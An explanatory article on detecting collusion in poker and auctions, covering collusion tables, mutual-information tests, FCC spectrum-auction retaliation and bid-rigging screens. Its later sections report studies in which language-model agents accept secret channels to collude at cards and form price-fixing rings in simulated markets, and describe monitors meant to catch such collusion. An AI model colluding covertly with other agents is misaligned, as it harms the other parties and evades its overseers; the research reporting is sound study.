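Online poker sites record every action in every hand, so an investigator can see how each player treats each rival over thousands of games. In most forms of poker, players hold private cards and bet into a shared pot. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise it. The pot goes to the last player left or, if several remain, to the one with the best cards. Everyone is supposed to play alone, but two players who secretly cooperate can take money from the rest of the table.

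### How partners help each other

Partners have four main methods:

- Soft play: a player avoids betting hard against a partner.
- Chip passing, or chip dumping: a player loses chips to a partner on purpose.
- Card sharing: partners tell each other what they hold.
- Squeezing: two partners keep raising until a third player, caught between them, folds.

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, describe a squeeze in which a player raises whenever a partner raises, whatever cards the player holds. A third player must pay for both raises to stay in, and may fold a hand that would have won. Mazrooei and colleagues class card sharing as cheating, because it gives players information that the game doesn't give them. In the other three methods of collusion, each action is legal by itself and only the combination is suspect.

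The rules of the Poker TDA (2026), a trade association, prescribe penalties for soft play and disqualification for chip dumping and other forms of collusion. Smaller cameras have made card sharing easier. In *Are Phone Bans the Answer to Major Poker Cheating Allegations?*, Sofen (2026) reports an allegation that a player in Las Vegas used a camera hidden in a hat to read cards as the dealer dealt them, then passed the information to a partner. A Los Angeles card room banned all electronic devices from its tables after similar accusations.

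### Why tournament players spare each other

In a tournament, players compete until one of them has all the chips, and prizes depend on the order in which the others go out. This gives players a reason to avoid confronting each other even if they aren't colluding.

The independent chip model is the standard way to convert chips into expected prize money. It assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals that player's share of the chips. To find the chance of finishing second, it removes the winner's chips and takes the player's share of what is left.

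Suppose A has 50% of the chips, B has 30% and C has 20%, and the prizes are 60, 40 and 0. C finishes first 20% of the time. If A wins, C has 20 of the remaining 50 chips, and if B wins, C has 20 of the remaining 70. C's chance of finishing second is therefore

0.5 × 20/50 + 0.3 × 20/70 = 0.286,

and C's expected prize is 0.2 × 60 + 0.286 × 40 = 23.4.

Now suppose A and B each bet 30% of all the chips on a fair coin. If A wins, B is out and C is sure of at least second place. If B wins, B has 60% of the chips, and A and C have 20% each. The model gives these expected prizes:

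| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 43.6 | 33.0 | 23.4 |
| If A wins the bet | 56 | 0 | 44 |
| If B wins the bet | 26 | 48 | 26 |
| Average after the bet | 41 | 24 | 35 |
| Change | −2.6 | −9.0 | +11.6 |

C gains 11.6 without playing a hand, and A and B together lose the same amount. A and B don't need an agreement to avoid this bet, because each loses by it. To break even, B would have to win the bet 69% of the time (33/48), and A about 59%. B should therefore fold a hand that would beat A's 60% of the time, even though the fold looks like a gift to A if you only count chips.

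Gilbert (2009), in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion*, proved that in general, under the model, a fair bet between two players lowers both their expected prizes and raises everyone else's, as long as someone still in the tournament will get less than the second prize. His proof splits the prizes into parts. Here, each of the top two players gets 40, and the winner gets another 20. A fair bet doesn't change anyone's chance of finishing first, so it affects only the chance of avoiding last place. Doubling a stack improves that chance by less than losing the stack reduces it. If the winner took everything, A and B would lose nothing on average by betting.

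The model ignores skill, but it works fairly well in practice. *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (Kim, 2025) compared its predictions with the results of real tournaments, using 2,500 sets of chip counts. The model predicted prizes better than a rule under which players finish in the order of their chip counts. With ten or fewer players left, those with small stacks won less than predicted and those with large stacks won more, by about half a percent of the prize money. These errors are far smaller than the 11.6% that C gains in the example.

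An investigator can use the same arithmetic to decide which chip transfers to look for. If A has 75% of the chips, B has 5% and C has 20%, A and B can expect 63.6 between them. If A loses chips to B until they have 40% each, their joint expectation rises to 77.3. If B instead gives A everything, it falls to 56. Within a tournament between equally skilled players, passing chips therefore helps most when it rescues a partner who is nearly out.

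Outside money can make other transfers worthwhile. In one event at the 2025 World Series of Poker, first prize was about $1.25 million, and one of the last two players stood to receive another $1 million from a poker site for winning. That player started far behind in chips and won after several hands that caused an uproar on social media. According to Card Player's *2026 World Series Of Poker Rule Change* (2026), the organisers withheld the winner's bracelet, split the top two prizes equally and banned both players. In 2026 they prohibited players from accepting outside payments that depend on results. The law professor Scott Burnham argues in Card Player's *Why Does The World Series Of Poker Have Such Detailed Rules?* that the rule on collusion did not quite fit the case, because it assumes the partners harm a third player.

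### The collusion table

Mazrooei and colleagues look for partners by estimating how each player's actions change what everyone can expect to win. Their method starts with a value function, Vⱼ(h). This is the amount that player j would win on average from point h in a hand if everybody followed a fixed reference strategy from then on. The effect of player k on player j is the sum of the changes that k's actions cause:

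C(j, k) = sum over k's actions of [Vⱼ(after the action) − Vⱼ(before it)].

Changes that occur when new cards appear go into a separate column for chance. The table below adapts an example from Mazrooei and colleagues, correcting an apparent misprint in C's effect on A, which should be +1 rather than +2 for the totals to work:

| | Caused by A | Caused by B | Caused by C | Caused by chance | Total |
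|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| Effect on B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| Effect on C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

Each column adds up to zero because one player's gain is another's loss. C won 30 and the other two lost, so you can't tell from the winnings that A and B might be partners. But C won by luck, and A and B each acted in ways that helped the other and hurt C.

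Mazrooei and colleagues turn the table into two scores for each pair. The total impact score adds up the effects that the two players had on themselves and each other. For A and B, it is

−3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12.

The marginal impact score measures how much better each player treated the other than the outsider. For A and B, it is

(8 − (−5)) + (13 − (−7)) = 33.

Both scores are negative for the other two pairs. At a larger table, the second score uses the average effect on all the outsiders.

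The method is based on how much the partners benefit, so an investigator doesn't have to know in advance what trick they are using. However, the scores depend on the reference strategy and may inaccurately measure how much an action helped.

### How well it worked

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of known human colluders, so they created their own with computer programs. The programs played a small three-player version of limit Texas Hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, three public cards appear later, and each of the two betting rounds allows up to four raises.

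The 14 programs were a strong and a weak version of each of seven types. Two types were partners. When they met, each tried to maximise its own winnings plus 0.9 times the other's, and otherwise they played normally. A third type always played normally. Two more defended themselves against collusion, one only when it faced partners and the other all the time. The last two were accidental colluders, which favoured whoever sat to their right or left and represented poor players whose mistakes happen to help someone else.

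Every possible group of three played a million hands. The 14 programs form 91 pairs, of which only two were really colluding, one strong and one weak. Mazrooei and colleagues averaged each pair's scores over the 12 groups that included both players, and repeated the analysis with a second reference strategy. The table shows where the real partners ranked among the 91 pairs:

| Reference strategy | Score | Strong partners | Weak partners |
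|---|---|---|---|
| First | Total impact | 1st | 2nd |
| First | Marginal impact | 2nd | 3rd |
| Second | Total impact | 1st | 4th |
| Second | Marginal impact | 2nd | 3rd |

An investigator who examined the top four pairs would find both colluding pairs every time, along with two innocent ones. The weak colluders lost money overall, so a search for unusually successful players would have missed them.

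No cut-off score reliably separated colluding pairs from innocent ones. With the first reference strategy, two accidental colluders had the highest marginal impact score, about 120, compared with 109 for the strong partners. On total impact, the weak partners scored 38.6 and an innocent pair scored 37.5, a negligible difference given that each score has a margin of error of about 15. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to decide which pairs people should investigate first, much as economists screen auctions for rigged bids.

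The same four pairs ranked highest when each group played only 100,000 hands. Mazrooei and colleagues note that professionals often play more than 400,000 hands a year online. But a professional spreads those hands over many opponents, while each pair in the smaller test played at least 1.2 million hands together.

The programs also played for chips rather than tournament prizes. In the earlier tournament example, B is right to fold a hand that would beat A's 60% of the time, and the fold helps A whether the investigator counts chips or prize money. A better test would be whether B also folds such hands against a stranger with as many chips as A.

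### Looking for connected actions

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look for players whose actions are connected, using a measure called mutual information. It shows how much one player's action reveals about another's:

I(X; Y) = sum of p(x, y) ln[p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y))].

Here, p(x, y) is the probability that the first player does x and the second does y, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each action separately. If the players act independently, p(x, y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm and the total are zero.

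Suppose one Rock Paper Scissors player picks moves at random, and another copies that player half the time and otherwise picks at random too. Each of the three matching pairs of moves has a probability of 2/9, compared with 1/9 for independent players. Each of the six other pairs has a probability of 1/18. The mutual information is

3 × (2/9) ln 2 + 6 × (1/18) ln(1/2) = 0.23.

If the second player always copied the first, it would be ln 3, or 1.10.

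Bonjour and colleagues found that mutual information could detect different levels of collusion in repeated games of Rock Paper Scissors, and then extended the method to poker. An investigator using it doesn't need to estimate the value of each action. But the method measures how closely players' actions are connected, not whether one player is helping another. A player who raises whenever a certain rival bets is as predictable from that rival's actions as one who folds whenever the rival bets, though only folding looks like help.

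Two players who aren't colluding can also act alike because they see the same public cards or face the same aggressive opponent. Comparing their actions only in similar situations reduces this problem, but leaves fewer hands to compare.

### Innocent pairs that look guilty

Players with similar styles can look like partners even if they have never communicated. In an experiment in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a trained program played Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, against two copies of OpenAI's o3 model. Both copies tried to maximise their expected winnings and treated every bid as an honest sign of the bidder's hand. According to the paper, this is probably "a subtle form of collusion", similar to two people committing to a strategy in advance. Friends who learned poker together could also play alike without agreeing to.

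A weak player who folds too often loses money to whoever bets most, and if the same aggressive player is usually at the table, the losses can look like deliberate transfers. Regular opponents may also go easy on each other because each expects the favour to be returned.

Collusion is hard to detect between players who rarely meet. With a thousand hands per group instead of a million, the margin of error in Mazrooei and colleagues' scores would be about 32 times as large, or roughly 470. The strongest partners in that study scored only about 100. In small samples, chance patterns also make the estimated mutual information between independent players positive on average. With three possible moves each, that average is about 2/N after N rounds. After 20 rounds it is 0.1, nearly half the value for the player who copies half the time.

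Large poker sites also have to test many pairs, almost all of them innocent. Suppose 100,000 pairs have shared enough hands to test, and 100 of them are colluding. The test catches 95% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. It then flags 95 colluding pairs and 999 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged pair is colluding is

95/(95 + 999) = 8.7%.

For half the flagged pairs to be guilty, the test would have to flag only about one innocent pair in a thousand.

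A very unusual score is weaker evidence of collusion when it is the highest of many. If scores follow a normal distribution, an innocent pair has about one chance in 32,000 of scoring at least four standard deviations above average. Among 99,900 innocent pairs, about three would do so.

Testing the flagged pairs again on new hands would help if the errors were random. With the same error rates, the second test would leave about 90 guilty pairs and 10 innocent ones. But a player with a bad habit would probably fail both tests. In Mazrooei and colleagues' experiment, the accidental colluders still looked suspicious even after a million hands per group.

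Hiding players' names could help separate bad habits from favouritism. If a site made some tables anonymous while still recording who was playing, a weak player should make the same mistakes there, but a colluder would not know whom to favour. The test would fail if partners told each other their seats by phone.

### Language models at the card table

Recent poker experiments with language models mostly measure how well they play. *PokerSkill* (2026), for example, tested GPT-5.5 and two Claude models over at least 5,000 hands each against the program GTO Wizard. It did not test whether the models favoured one rival over another.

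*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) comes closer to testing soft play. It uses Liar's Bar, a four-player card game in which players put cards face down and claim that they match a target. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and losing a challenge increases a player's risk of elimination. A player who never challenges a partner therefore protects the partner's bluffs.

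Zeng and Rudzicz offered models either a private channel to one other player or a secret hint telling both partners not to challenge each other. The offer said that this was unfair to everyone else. Ten of the twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but often accepted when neutral wording replaced the warning about unfairness. In games between four smaller models, partners coordinated against the others and gained an advantage. Models wrote their own messages in the private channel, but the hint told them what to do, so the results with the hint are weak evidence that models invent soft play themselves.

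The models were also selective about their partners. When they accepted the hint, GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 97% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose GPT-4.1 99% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz shuffled the list of candidates, so its order can't explain these choices. The models may have expected a particular partner to be useful, or just preferred it. Claude refused every invitation, so most of the partnerships that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 proposed never began, and a detector that examined only play would have missed these attempts.

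Investigators may be able to see more of a language model than of a person, including its messages and internal activations, but they can still make false accusations. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that in simulated markets, a monitor reading every seller's messages flagged nine of ten markets that had no collusion. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) presents a method that uses activations to find colluding pairs, but the method can confuse a pair with the remaining agents, so a person still has to decide which group is colluding. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) recommends making tests of such monitors harder by including honest groups that resemble colluders, such as agents that refuse instructions to collude.

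No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply collusion tables to language models playing poker. The tables would suit this setting well, because researchers can make the same models play millions of hands with names shown, hidden or swapped.

### What hand records can prove about intent

Card sharing can leave the clearest evidence. Yan (2010) argues in *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge* that sites can hardly stop players from exchanging card information by phone, but that experts can find traces of it in the game records. If a poker player faced 20 close decisions in which the right choice depended on another player's hidden cards, someone guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. An investigator who tested 100,000 pairs of players would expect only 0.1 such results by chance. But such a result would prove only that the player had received the information, which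 could have come from a hidden camera or the other player's hacked computer.

Soft play is harder to prove because a player could always have misjudged a hand. The most suspicious case is a player who holds an unbeatable hand, acts last in the final round and checks, when a bet could only have won more chips. Under Poker TDA's rules, even this check is not automatically soft play, and the tournament director decides.

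Agreements between players can also be hard to detect from hand records. When one player has bet everything, two others may both call and then stop betting against each other. If all three hands are equally likely to win, the first player survives a third of the time with both opponents still in, but half the time if one makes the other fold by betting. Both opponents move up in the prizes if the first player is eliminated, so each has a selfish reason not to bet. Poker TDA's rules forbid them to agree on this, but the record looks the same if each decides independently.

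Programs can also appear to collude when they are not colluding. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two entries in a 2005 tournament that kept cooperating with the winning program while it exploited them, but did not do so with standard programs. This made them look like accomplices, but analysis showed that the winner's ordinary method of correcting its play had triggered a weakness in both. The paper concludes that collusion is essentially undetectable when the behaviour that triggers it is reasonable in its own right.

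Organisers can instead regulate players' interests in each other's results. In November 2026, after allegations of soft play on the live stream Hustler Casino Live, its operators cleared one player of cheating but suspended that player and another for breaking its conflict-of-interest policies, according to PokerNews' *Hustler Casino Live Clears Britney of Cheating But Hands Out Suspensions* (2026). An organiser can enforce such a rule without proving why anyone folded.

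## Auctions in which bidders care who wins

A company bidding in an auction may have an obvious reason to favour one rival over another, because it will have to compete with the winner for years afterwards, whereas a poker player's reason for favouring a rival is usually hidden.

Auction theory usually assumes that losing bidders don't care who wins. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) drop that assumption in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*. In their model, each buyer has a value for the item and, for each rival, a loss it would suffer if that rival won. They call these losses identity-dependent externalities. For example, a cost-cutting patent does more damage to the losing companies if it goes to a rival that can make better use of it.

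### Bidding to keep a rival out

Suppose company B values a licence at 4. It loses 5 if a strong rival, S, wins the licence, but only 1 if a weak rival, W, does. Each rival values the licence at 8, and B bids against one of them in an auction where the price rises until only one bidder remains.

Against S, B gets 4 − p from winning at price p and −5 from losing, so it should keep bidding until the price reaches 9. S drops out at 8, so B wins and ends up with 4 − 8 = −4. B has paid twice what the licence is worth to it, but is still better off than if S had won. Against W, B should stop at 5.

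If the auctioneer hides the rival's name and each rival is equally likely, losing costs B an average of 3, so B stops at 7:

| Rival | Names shown | B's result | Names hidden | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | B wins at 8 | −4 | S wins at 7 | −5 |
| W | W wins at 5 | −1 | W wins at 7 | −1 |

Hiding the name removes B's blocking bid against S and raises the average price from 6.5 to 7, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better result for the companies as a whole. When S wins, S gains 8 and B loses 5, a total of 3, whereas the licence is worth 4 to B. This total excludes customers, who benefit from S winning if B's loss comes from S offering them a better deal.

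B also has to be unsure enough about who its rival is. If B faces S with probability q, losing costs B 1 + 4q on average, so B bids up to 5 + 4q. When q is above 3/4, that limit exceeds 8 and B blocks the rival without seeing its name.

The price can provide that information. Suppose S always values the licence at 8, but W does so only a quarter of the time and otherwise drops out at 5. B can safely stay in until 5, because beating W at that price leaves it with −1, the same as losing to W. If the rival keeps bidding above 5, the chance that it is S rises from 50% to

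0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%.

B then bids up to 8.2 and wins at 8. Hiding bidders' names therefore protects a strong newcomer only if some other bidders will pay as much.

### Spite

A spiteful bidder dislikes any rival's gain. Suppose B suffers no loss from either rival's business but counts half of the winner's profit as its own loss. If B drops out at 4, the rival makes a profit of 4, which B counts as a loss of 2. If B knows that the rival will bid up to 8, it does better to stay in until just below 8, which leaves the rival almost no profit.

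The bidder in the earlier example has no reason to do this, because it loses 1 if W wins, whatever W pays. Hiding names would change that bidder's behaviour but not the spiteful bidder's. A bidder who is spiteful towards only one rival would run up the price when it sees that rival's name and stop when the auctioneer hides the name.

Spite affects the price most when the winner pays the second-highest bid, since a bidder can then raise the price without winning. In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007) found that even slight spite makes such an auction earn more on average than one in which winners pay their own bids. But a spiteful bidder that misjudges its rival may win at a price it regrets.

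### Making the losers pay

A seller can exploit buyers' fears of each other. Suppose three countries each value a weapon at 4, and each loses 3 if either of the others gets it. The seller can earn at most 7 by selling it, because a buyer will pay 4 for the weapon and 3 to keep it from the others. But the seller can instead offer to keep the weapon if all three pay, and threaten to give it to a rival of any country that refuses. Each will pay up to 3, for a total of 9.

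Jehiel and colleagues show that, when everyone knows what the item is worth to each bidder and how much each would be harmed if another bidder won, the seller does best by keeping the item if, whoever won, the total harm to the losers would exceed the item's worth to the winner. They compare this with Ukraine, which inherited a nuclear arsenal from the Soviet Union. Russia and the United States had no use for the weapons but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to dismantle them, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and $350 million towards dismantling, while Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of its debt.

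The seller can also profit from this fear when it doesn't know how much each buyer values the item. In an example with two buyers, each buyer's value and the loss that buyer would cause the other by winning are random numbers between 0 and 1. The seller's best plan is to sell only if the higher value is above 3/4, and to charge 3/8 even to a buyer with no chance of winning. Its average revenue is then about 1.11, more than the item could be worth to either buyer. Without these losses, its best average revenue would be about 0.42.

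The plan depends on whether the seller can commit to its threat, which it may not want to carry out once a buyer has refused. Staying away doesn't protect buyers, since a rival's win hurts them anyway. Even so, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) found in *Strategic nonparticipation* that some buyers in a related model of a sale do best by not taking part. This makes sense if their presence would make a rival they fear bid harder.

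A seller can also make losers indifferent to who wins. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006) describes an auction that adjusts each loser's payment to exactly offset the harm or benefit that loser gets from the winner's identity. In the licence example, B would pay 4 less if it lost to S than if it lost to W, so it would have no reason to block S in particular.

### Code bids and retaliation

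The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned licences to use radio frequencies since 1994. In its early auctions, companies bid on hundreds of local licences at once, and after each round everyone could see who had bid what. An auction continued until a round passed with no new bids on any licence. A company that wanted a rival to leave one market could therefore put pressure on it by bidding against it in another.

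*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) examines an auction of 1,479 licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. In one case, USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. USWest then bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that the contest over Rochester had provoked the bid. McLeod retook Waterloo for $345,000, $58,000 more than its earlier bid, and bid on Rochester again. USWest responded by bidding $62,378 for McLeod's licence in Marshalltown, Iowa, and won Rochester.

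Bidders could sometimes signal to a rival without a code. After NextWave repeatedly outbid NorthCoast in Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for a licence in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on which NextWave had been the high bidder for more than 100 rounds. NextWave paid more to get it back, and NorthCoast won the Canton licence.

To find such cases, Cramton and Schwartz had a computer search all 23,157 bids for bidders that had just lost the lead on one licence and then bid against the rival that took it, in another market where they had shown no recent interest. They checked the candidates by hand and kept 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 of which used codes. In 19 of the 37, the retaliator won the licence it wanted within five rounds. Cramton and Schwartz stress that this evidence is circumstantial and that the bidders' intentions are unknown.

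Cramton and Schwartz found mixed evidence on how much retaliation lowered prices. The licences that companies won after successful retaliation sold for only $12 million to $17 million less in total than their model predicted, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. But six companies that regularly used these tactics won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid $2.52 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. After adjustment for differences between markets and for unusually high payments by one company, Sprint, they still paid about 31% less ($3.06 compared with $4.41).

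Cramton and Schwartz suggest that the threat of retaliation kept rivals out of many markets where no visible fight occurred. That would explain why the direct effect was small but the overall advantage was large. But the six companies, which included AT&T, may also have been better at finding bargains. On the third block, where there was more competition, they paid about the same as everyone else before the adjustment and 16% less after it.

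This retaliation depended on bidders knowing each other's identities, but it didn't require them to dislike anyone. USWest needed to know which licences McLeod wanted, and McLeod needed to know who was retaliating against it.

### Hiding the bidders

The FCC first stopped companies from writing messages in the last three digits of their bids. Under "click-box" bidding, they choose from a short list of prices. They can still retaliate, as T-Mobile appears to have done in the AWS-1 auction of 2006. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, report that Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii, where T-Mobile had led for about 60 rounds. T-Mobile immediately bid to get Hawaii back and also bid, for the only time in the auction, on Cavalier's licence in Columbia, Missouri. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

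The FCC had planned to hide bidders' names in that auction unless there was enough competition, which it defined as bidders having qualified to buy at least three times as much as was for sale. They had qualified to buy 3.04 times as much, so the names stayed visible.

Critics argued that established companies then used retaliation to keep out newcomers. According to Next TV's *Critic*, the economist Gregory Rose, writing for a law firm that campaigned for anonymous bidding, concluded that these companies had blocked a group combining the satellite television companies EchoStar and DirecTV. The group effectively withdrew after round 11. But a newcomer that needs licences across the country may leave even without retaliation if the total price exceeds its budget. If established companies did single out newcomers, they may have done so for the same reason that B blocked S, since a new national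 competitor would hurt them more than an existing one with a few more licences.

For the next large auction, of frequencies around 700 MHz in 2008, the FCC decided to hide bidders' identities however much competition it expected. Bajari and Yeo compared the two auctions using increasingly strict definitions of retaliation:

| Definition of a bout of retaliation | AWS-1, names shown | 700 MHz, names hidden |
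|---|---|---|
| A bidder loses its lead to a rival, then attacks a licence that only the rival had seemed to want | 317 | 275 |
| Same, and only one rival and one licence fit the pattern | 136 | 78 |
| Same, and the bidder's later bids also fit a punishment | 38 | 17 |
| Total bids in the auction | 16,197 | 36,418 |

By the strictest definition, retaliation fell from about 23 bouts per 10,000 bids to 5. Bidders in the 700 MHz auction couldn't see whom they were attacking, so unless they had guessed, the bouts there were coincidences that the method counted as retaliation. A similar number of coincidences in AWS-1 would account for most of the 317 bouts under the loosest definition and nearly half of the 38 under the strictest. Public Knowledge, a campaign group, reports that Rose found 31 cases in the same auction, 13 of them immediately successful.

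Bajari and Yeo don't treat the drop as proof that anonymity worked. The auctions sold different frequencies to different companies, and the 700 MHz auction let companies bid on packages of some licences. With only two auctions to compare, the effect of hiding names can't be separated from the effects of those differences.

Hiding names also has drawbacks. RCR Wireless reports that some companies wanted to know whom they were bidding against to be more confident in their own bids. The FCC replied that years of earlier sales already gave them a good idea of what licences were worth. MetroPCS argued that anonymity would hurt small companies because seeing who else is bidding reassures their lenders.

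The FCC has nevertheless continued to hide bidders' names in all its recent spectrum auctions. In a July 2026 public notice about an auction planned for April 2027, it proposes to publish only the prices and the total demand in each area after each round. Until the auction ends, it would also hide each company's deposit, the areas it had selected and how much it was eligible to buy. Those details could identify a bidder, since few companies can afford to bid for licences across the whole country.

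### Testing for a bidding ring

A bidding ring is a group of competitors who decide among themselves who will win. In public procurement, where the lowest bid usually wins a contract, the other members often submit high "cover bids" to make the auction look competitive. Most tests for rings are based on signs that these bids don't reflect the bidders' real costs.

Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, studied highway contracts on Long Island, where a court had convicted one company of rigging bids. Their test uses the order of the bids. Let x be a measure of a company's cost advantage, such as spare capacity, and let b be the importance of that advantage. The chance that company i submits the lowest bid is

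exp(b·xᵢ)/[sum of exp(b·xⱼ) over all bidders].

The investigator estimates b from who wins, then removes the winners and estimates b again from the order of the losing bids. If a company with spare capacity is twice as likely to win as one without it, it should also be twice as likely to come second when a third company wins. Porter and Zona found that the two estimates agreed for companies outside the suspected ring but not for those inside it, whose losing bids didn't follow costs in the same way.

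Porter and Zona's later study of school milk contracts in Ohio (1999) used transport costs to look for collusion. A dairy should charge more to deliver to distant schools, but the suspected dairies tended to bid lower for distant schools than for nearby ones. This makes sense if they were protecting each other's local customers while competing elsewhere. They estimated that collusion raised prices by an average of about 6.5%.

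Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, proposed two tests that don't require a list of suspects. Both start by predicting each company's bid from public information about costs, such as its distance from the site and its current workload. The investigator then checks whether

- the unexplained parts of two companies' bids are unrelated, since competitors bid without seeing each other's private estimates
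- a company's bid stays the same when two of its rivals swap costs, since a competitor should care what its rivals' costs are but not which rival has which.

The second test is the statistical equivalent of an experiment that swaps players' names while keeping their strengths the same. Bajari and Ye applied both tests to road repair contracts in the American Midwest. Most pairs of companies passed. A final comparison of models, using industry experts' estimates of profit margins, favoured competition over collusion.

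An innocent company could fail either test. Two companies may both know that a site has difficult ground, which raises both their bids but doesn't appear in the investigator's data. And if a bidder fears one particular rival, as B fears S, its bid will depend on which rival has the low costs, even if it has never spoken to a rival.

In *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (2023), Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by looking only at auctions where the two lowest bids are almost equal. Competing companies can't control who wins such a close contest, so narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike on average, including in how likely they are to have held the previous contract. If the narrow winners are much more likely to have held it, a ring may be reserving contracts for its members. Lower costs can't easily explain the difference, because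 a company with lower costs would win more often by a clear margin, not just in near ties. Kawai and colleagues applied this test to procurement auctions in Japan and to the Ohio milk data, where it flagged the same dairies that Porter and Zona had suspected.

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, used a similar idea on Japanese construction contracts. If every bid was above the government's secret maximum price, the companies bid again. The lowest bidder in the first round was also lowest in the second about 97% of the time, even when the first-round bids were nearly tied, but the companies in second and third place often swapped places. Kawai and Nakabayashi identified about 1,000 companies whose bids were inconsistent with competition. These companies had won nearly a fifth of the contracts in the data, worth about $8.6 billion.

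### How a ring can adapt

A ring that knows about the near-tie test can keep its cover bids well above the winning bid, but the resulting gap can also reveal collusion. Suppose a company with costs of 90 wins with a bid of 100, and its rivals never bid between 100 and 102. It could have bid just under 102 and raised its profit from 10 to nearly 12 without risking the contract. A competitive company should notice this over many auctions. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found such a gap in Japanese data.

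Ring members can also avoid detection by each working out an honest bid and then adding 10%. The bids would keep their normal order and relation to costs, so neither Porter and Zona's test nor either of Bajari and Ye's would detect the collusion. But the ring could no longer choose the winner, and each member would still be tempted to undercut the others by adding only 9%.

Machine learning can combine many weak signs of collusion. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, used a neural network that learns how much weight to give connections in the data. They trained it on some markets and tested it on others. It classified an average of 91% of cases correctly across eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, and 84% when they extended the test to 12 markets.

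In a routine search, many of the auctions the network flagged could be honest, just as most of the pairs flagged in a search for poker cheats can be innocent. If 10% of auctions were rigged and the network correctly classified 84% of both rigged and honest auctions, only 37% of the auctions it flagged would be rigged. The network is also trained on cartels that investigators have already caught, which may be more careless than those that haven't been caught.

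Bidders outside a ring may have little reason to report it. In procurement, a ring's high bids make it easier for an outsider to win at a good price. In *Agent Modeling of Human Interaction*, Lev (2015) also found that in contests where everyone pays their bid but only one wins, secret collusion increased the colluders' expected profits and sometimes those of players who knew nothing about it.

### Language models as traders

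Language models have formed rings without being told to. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated markets in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded over eight rounds. Each model was told to maximise its own profit. In every round, buyers submitted secret bids and sellers secret asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint. For example, if a buyer bids 70 and a seller asks 50, they trade at 60. If the sellers agree to ask at least 66, the price rises to 68.

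The models could also message anyone in the market. The prompts didn't suggest any use for the messages, but every model tested used them to coordinate prices in some games. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns making the most profitable trades. One Grok 4 agent proposed a rotation, "Next cycle S3, then S2", and told another seller to sit out when it could not trade profitably.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each model's conduct for illegality out of ten. The share of games with a score of at least seven ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores are a rough guide at best, because they don't measure how far prices rose and o3 was one of the models it judged. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, repeatedly rejected collusion in Andon Labs' vending test.

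The sellers saw only labels such as S1 and S2, not company or model names. The labels were enough for a rotation, which requires everyone to know whose turn it is. Sellers can agree on a minimum price without labels, but they need them to punish a particular seller who undercuts it. The simulation had no version with the labels hidden or reshuffled every round, so its results don't show how much the agreements depended on them.

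In another version, agents could not write to others on their own side of the market, and some models made arrangements with the other side instead. Claude Opus 4, as a seller, agreed with a buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so that they traded at 52, and it confirmed the arrangement six times. o3 rated this a nine for illegality, but sellers and buyers also agree on prices in ordinary trade. One DeepSeek agent used its arrangement to sell below the other sellers' minimum prices, which is closer to breaking up a cartel than to forming one.

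Removing messages between bidders may not prevent collusion. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that models setting prices without communicating still kept prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. They found similar behaviour in auctions. The FCC hides bidders' names and forbids companies to discuss their bids with each other, but neither rule would stop identical models from independently bidding low.
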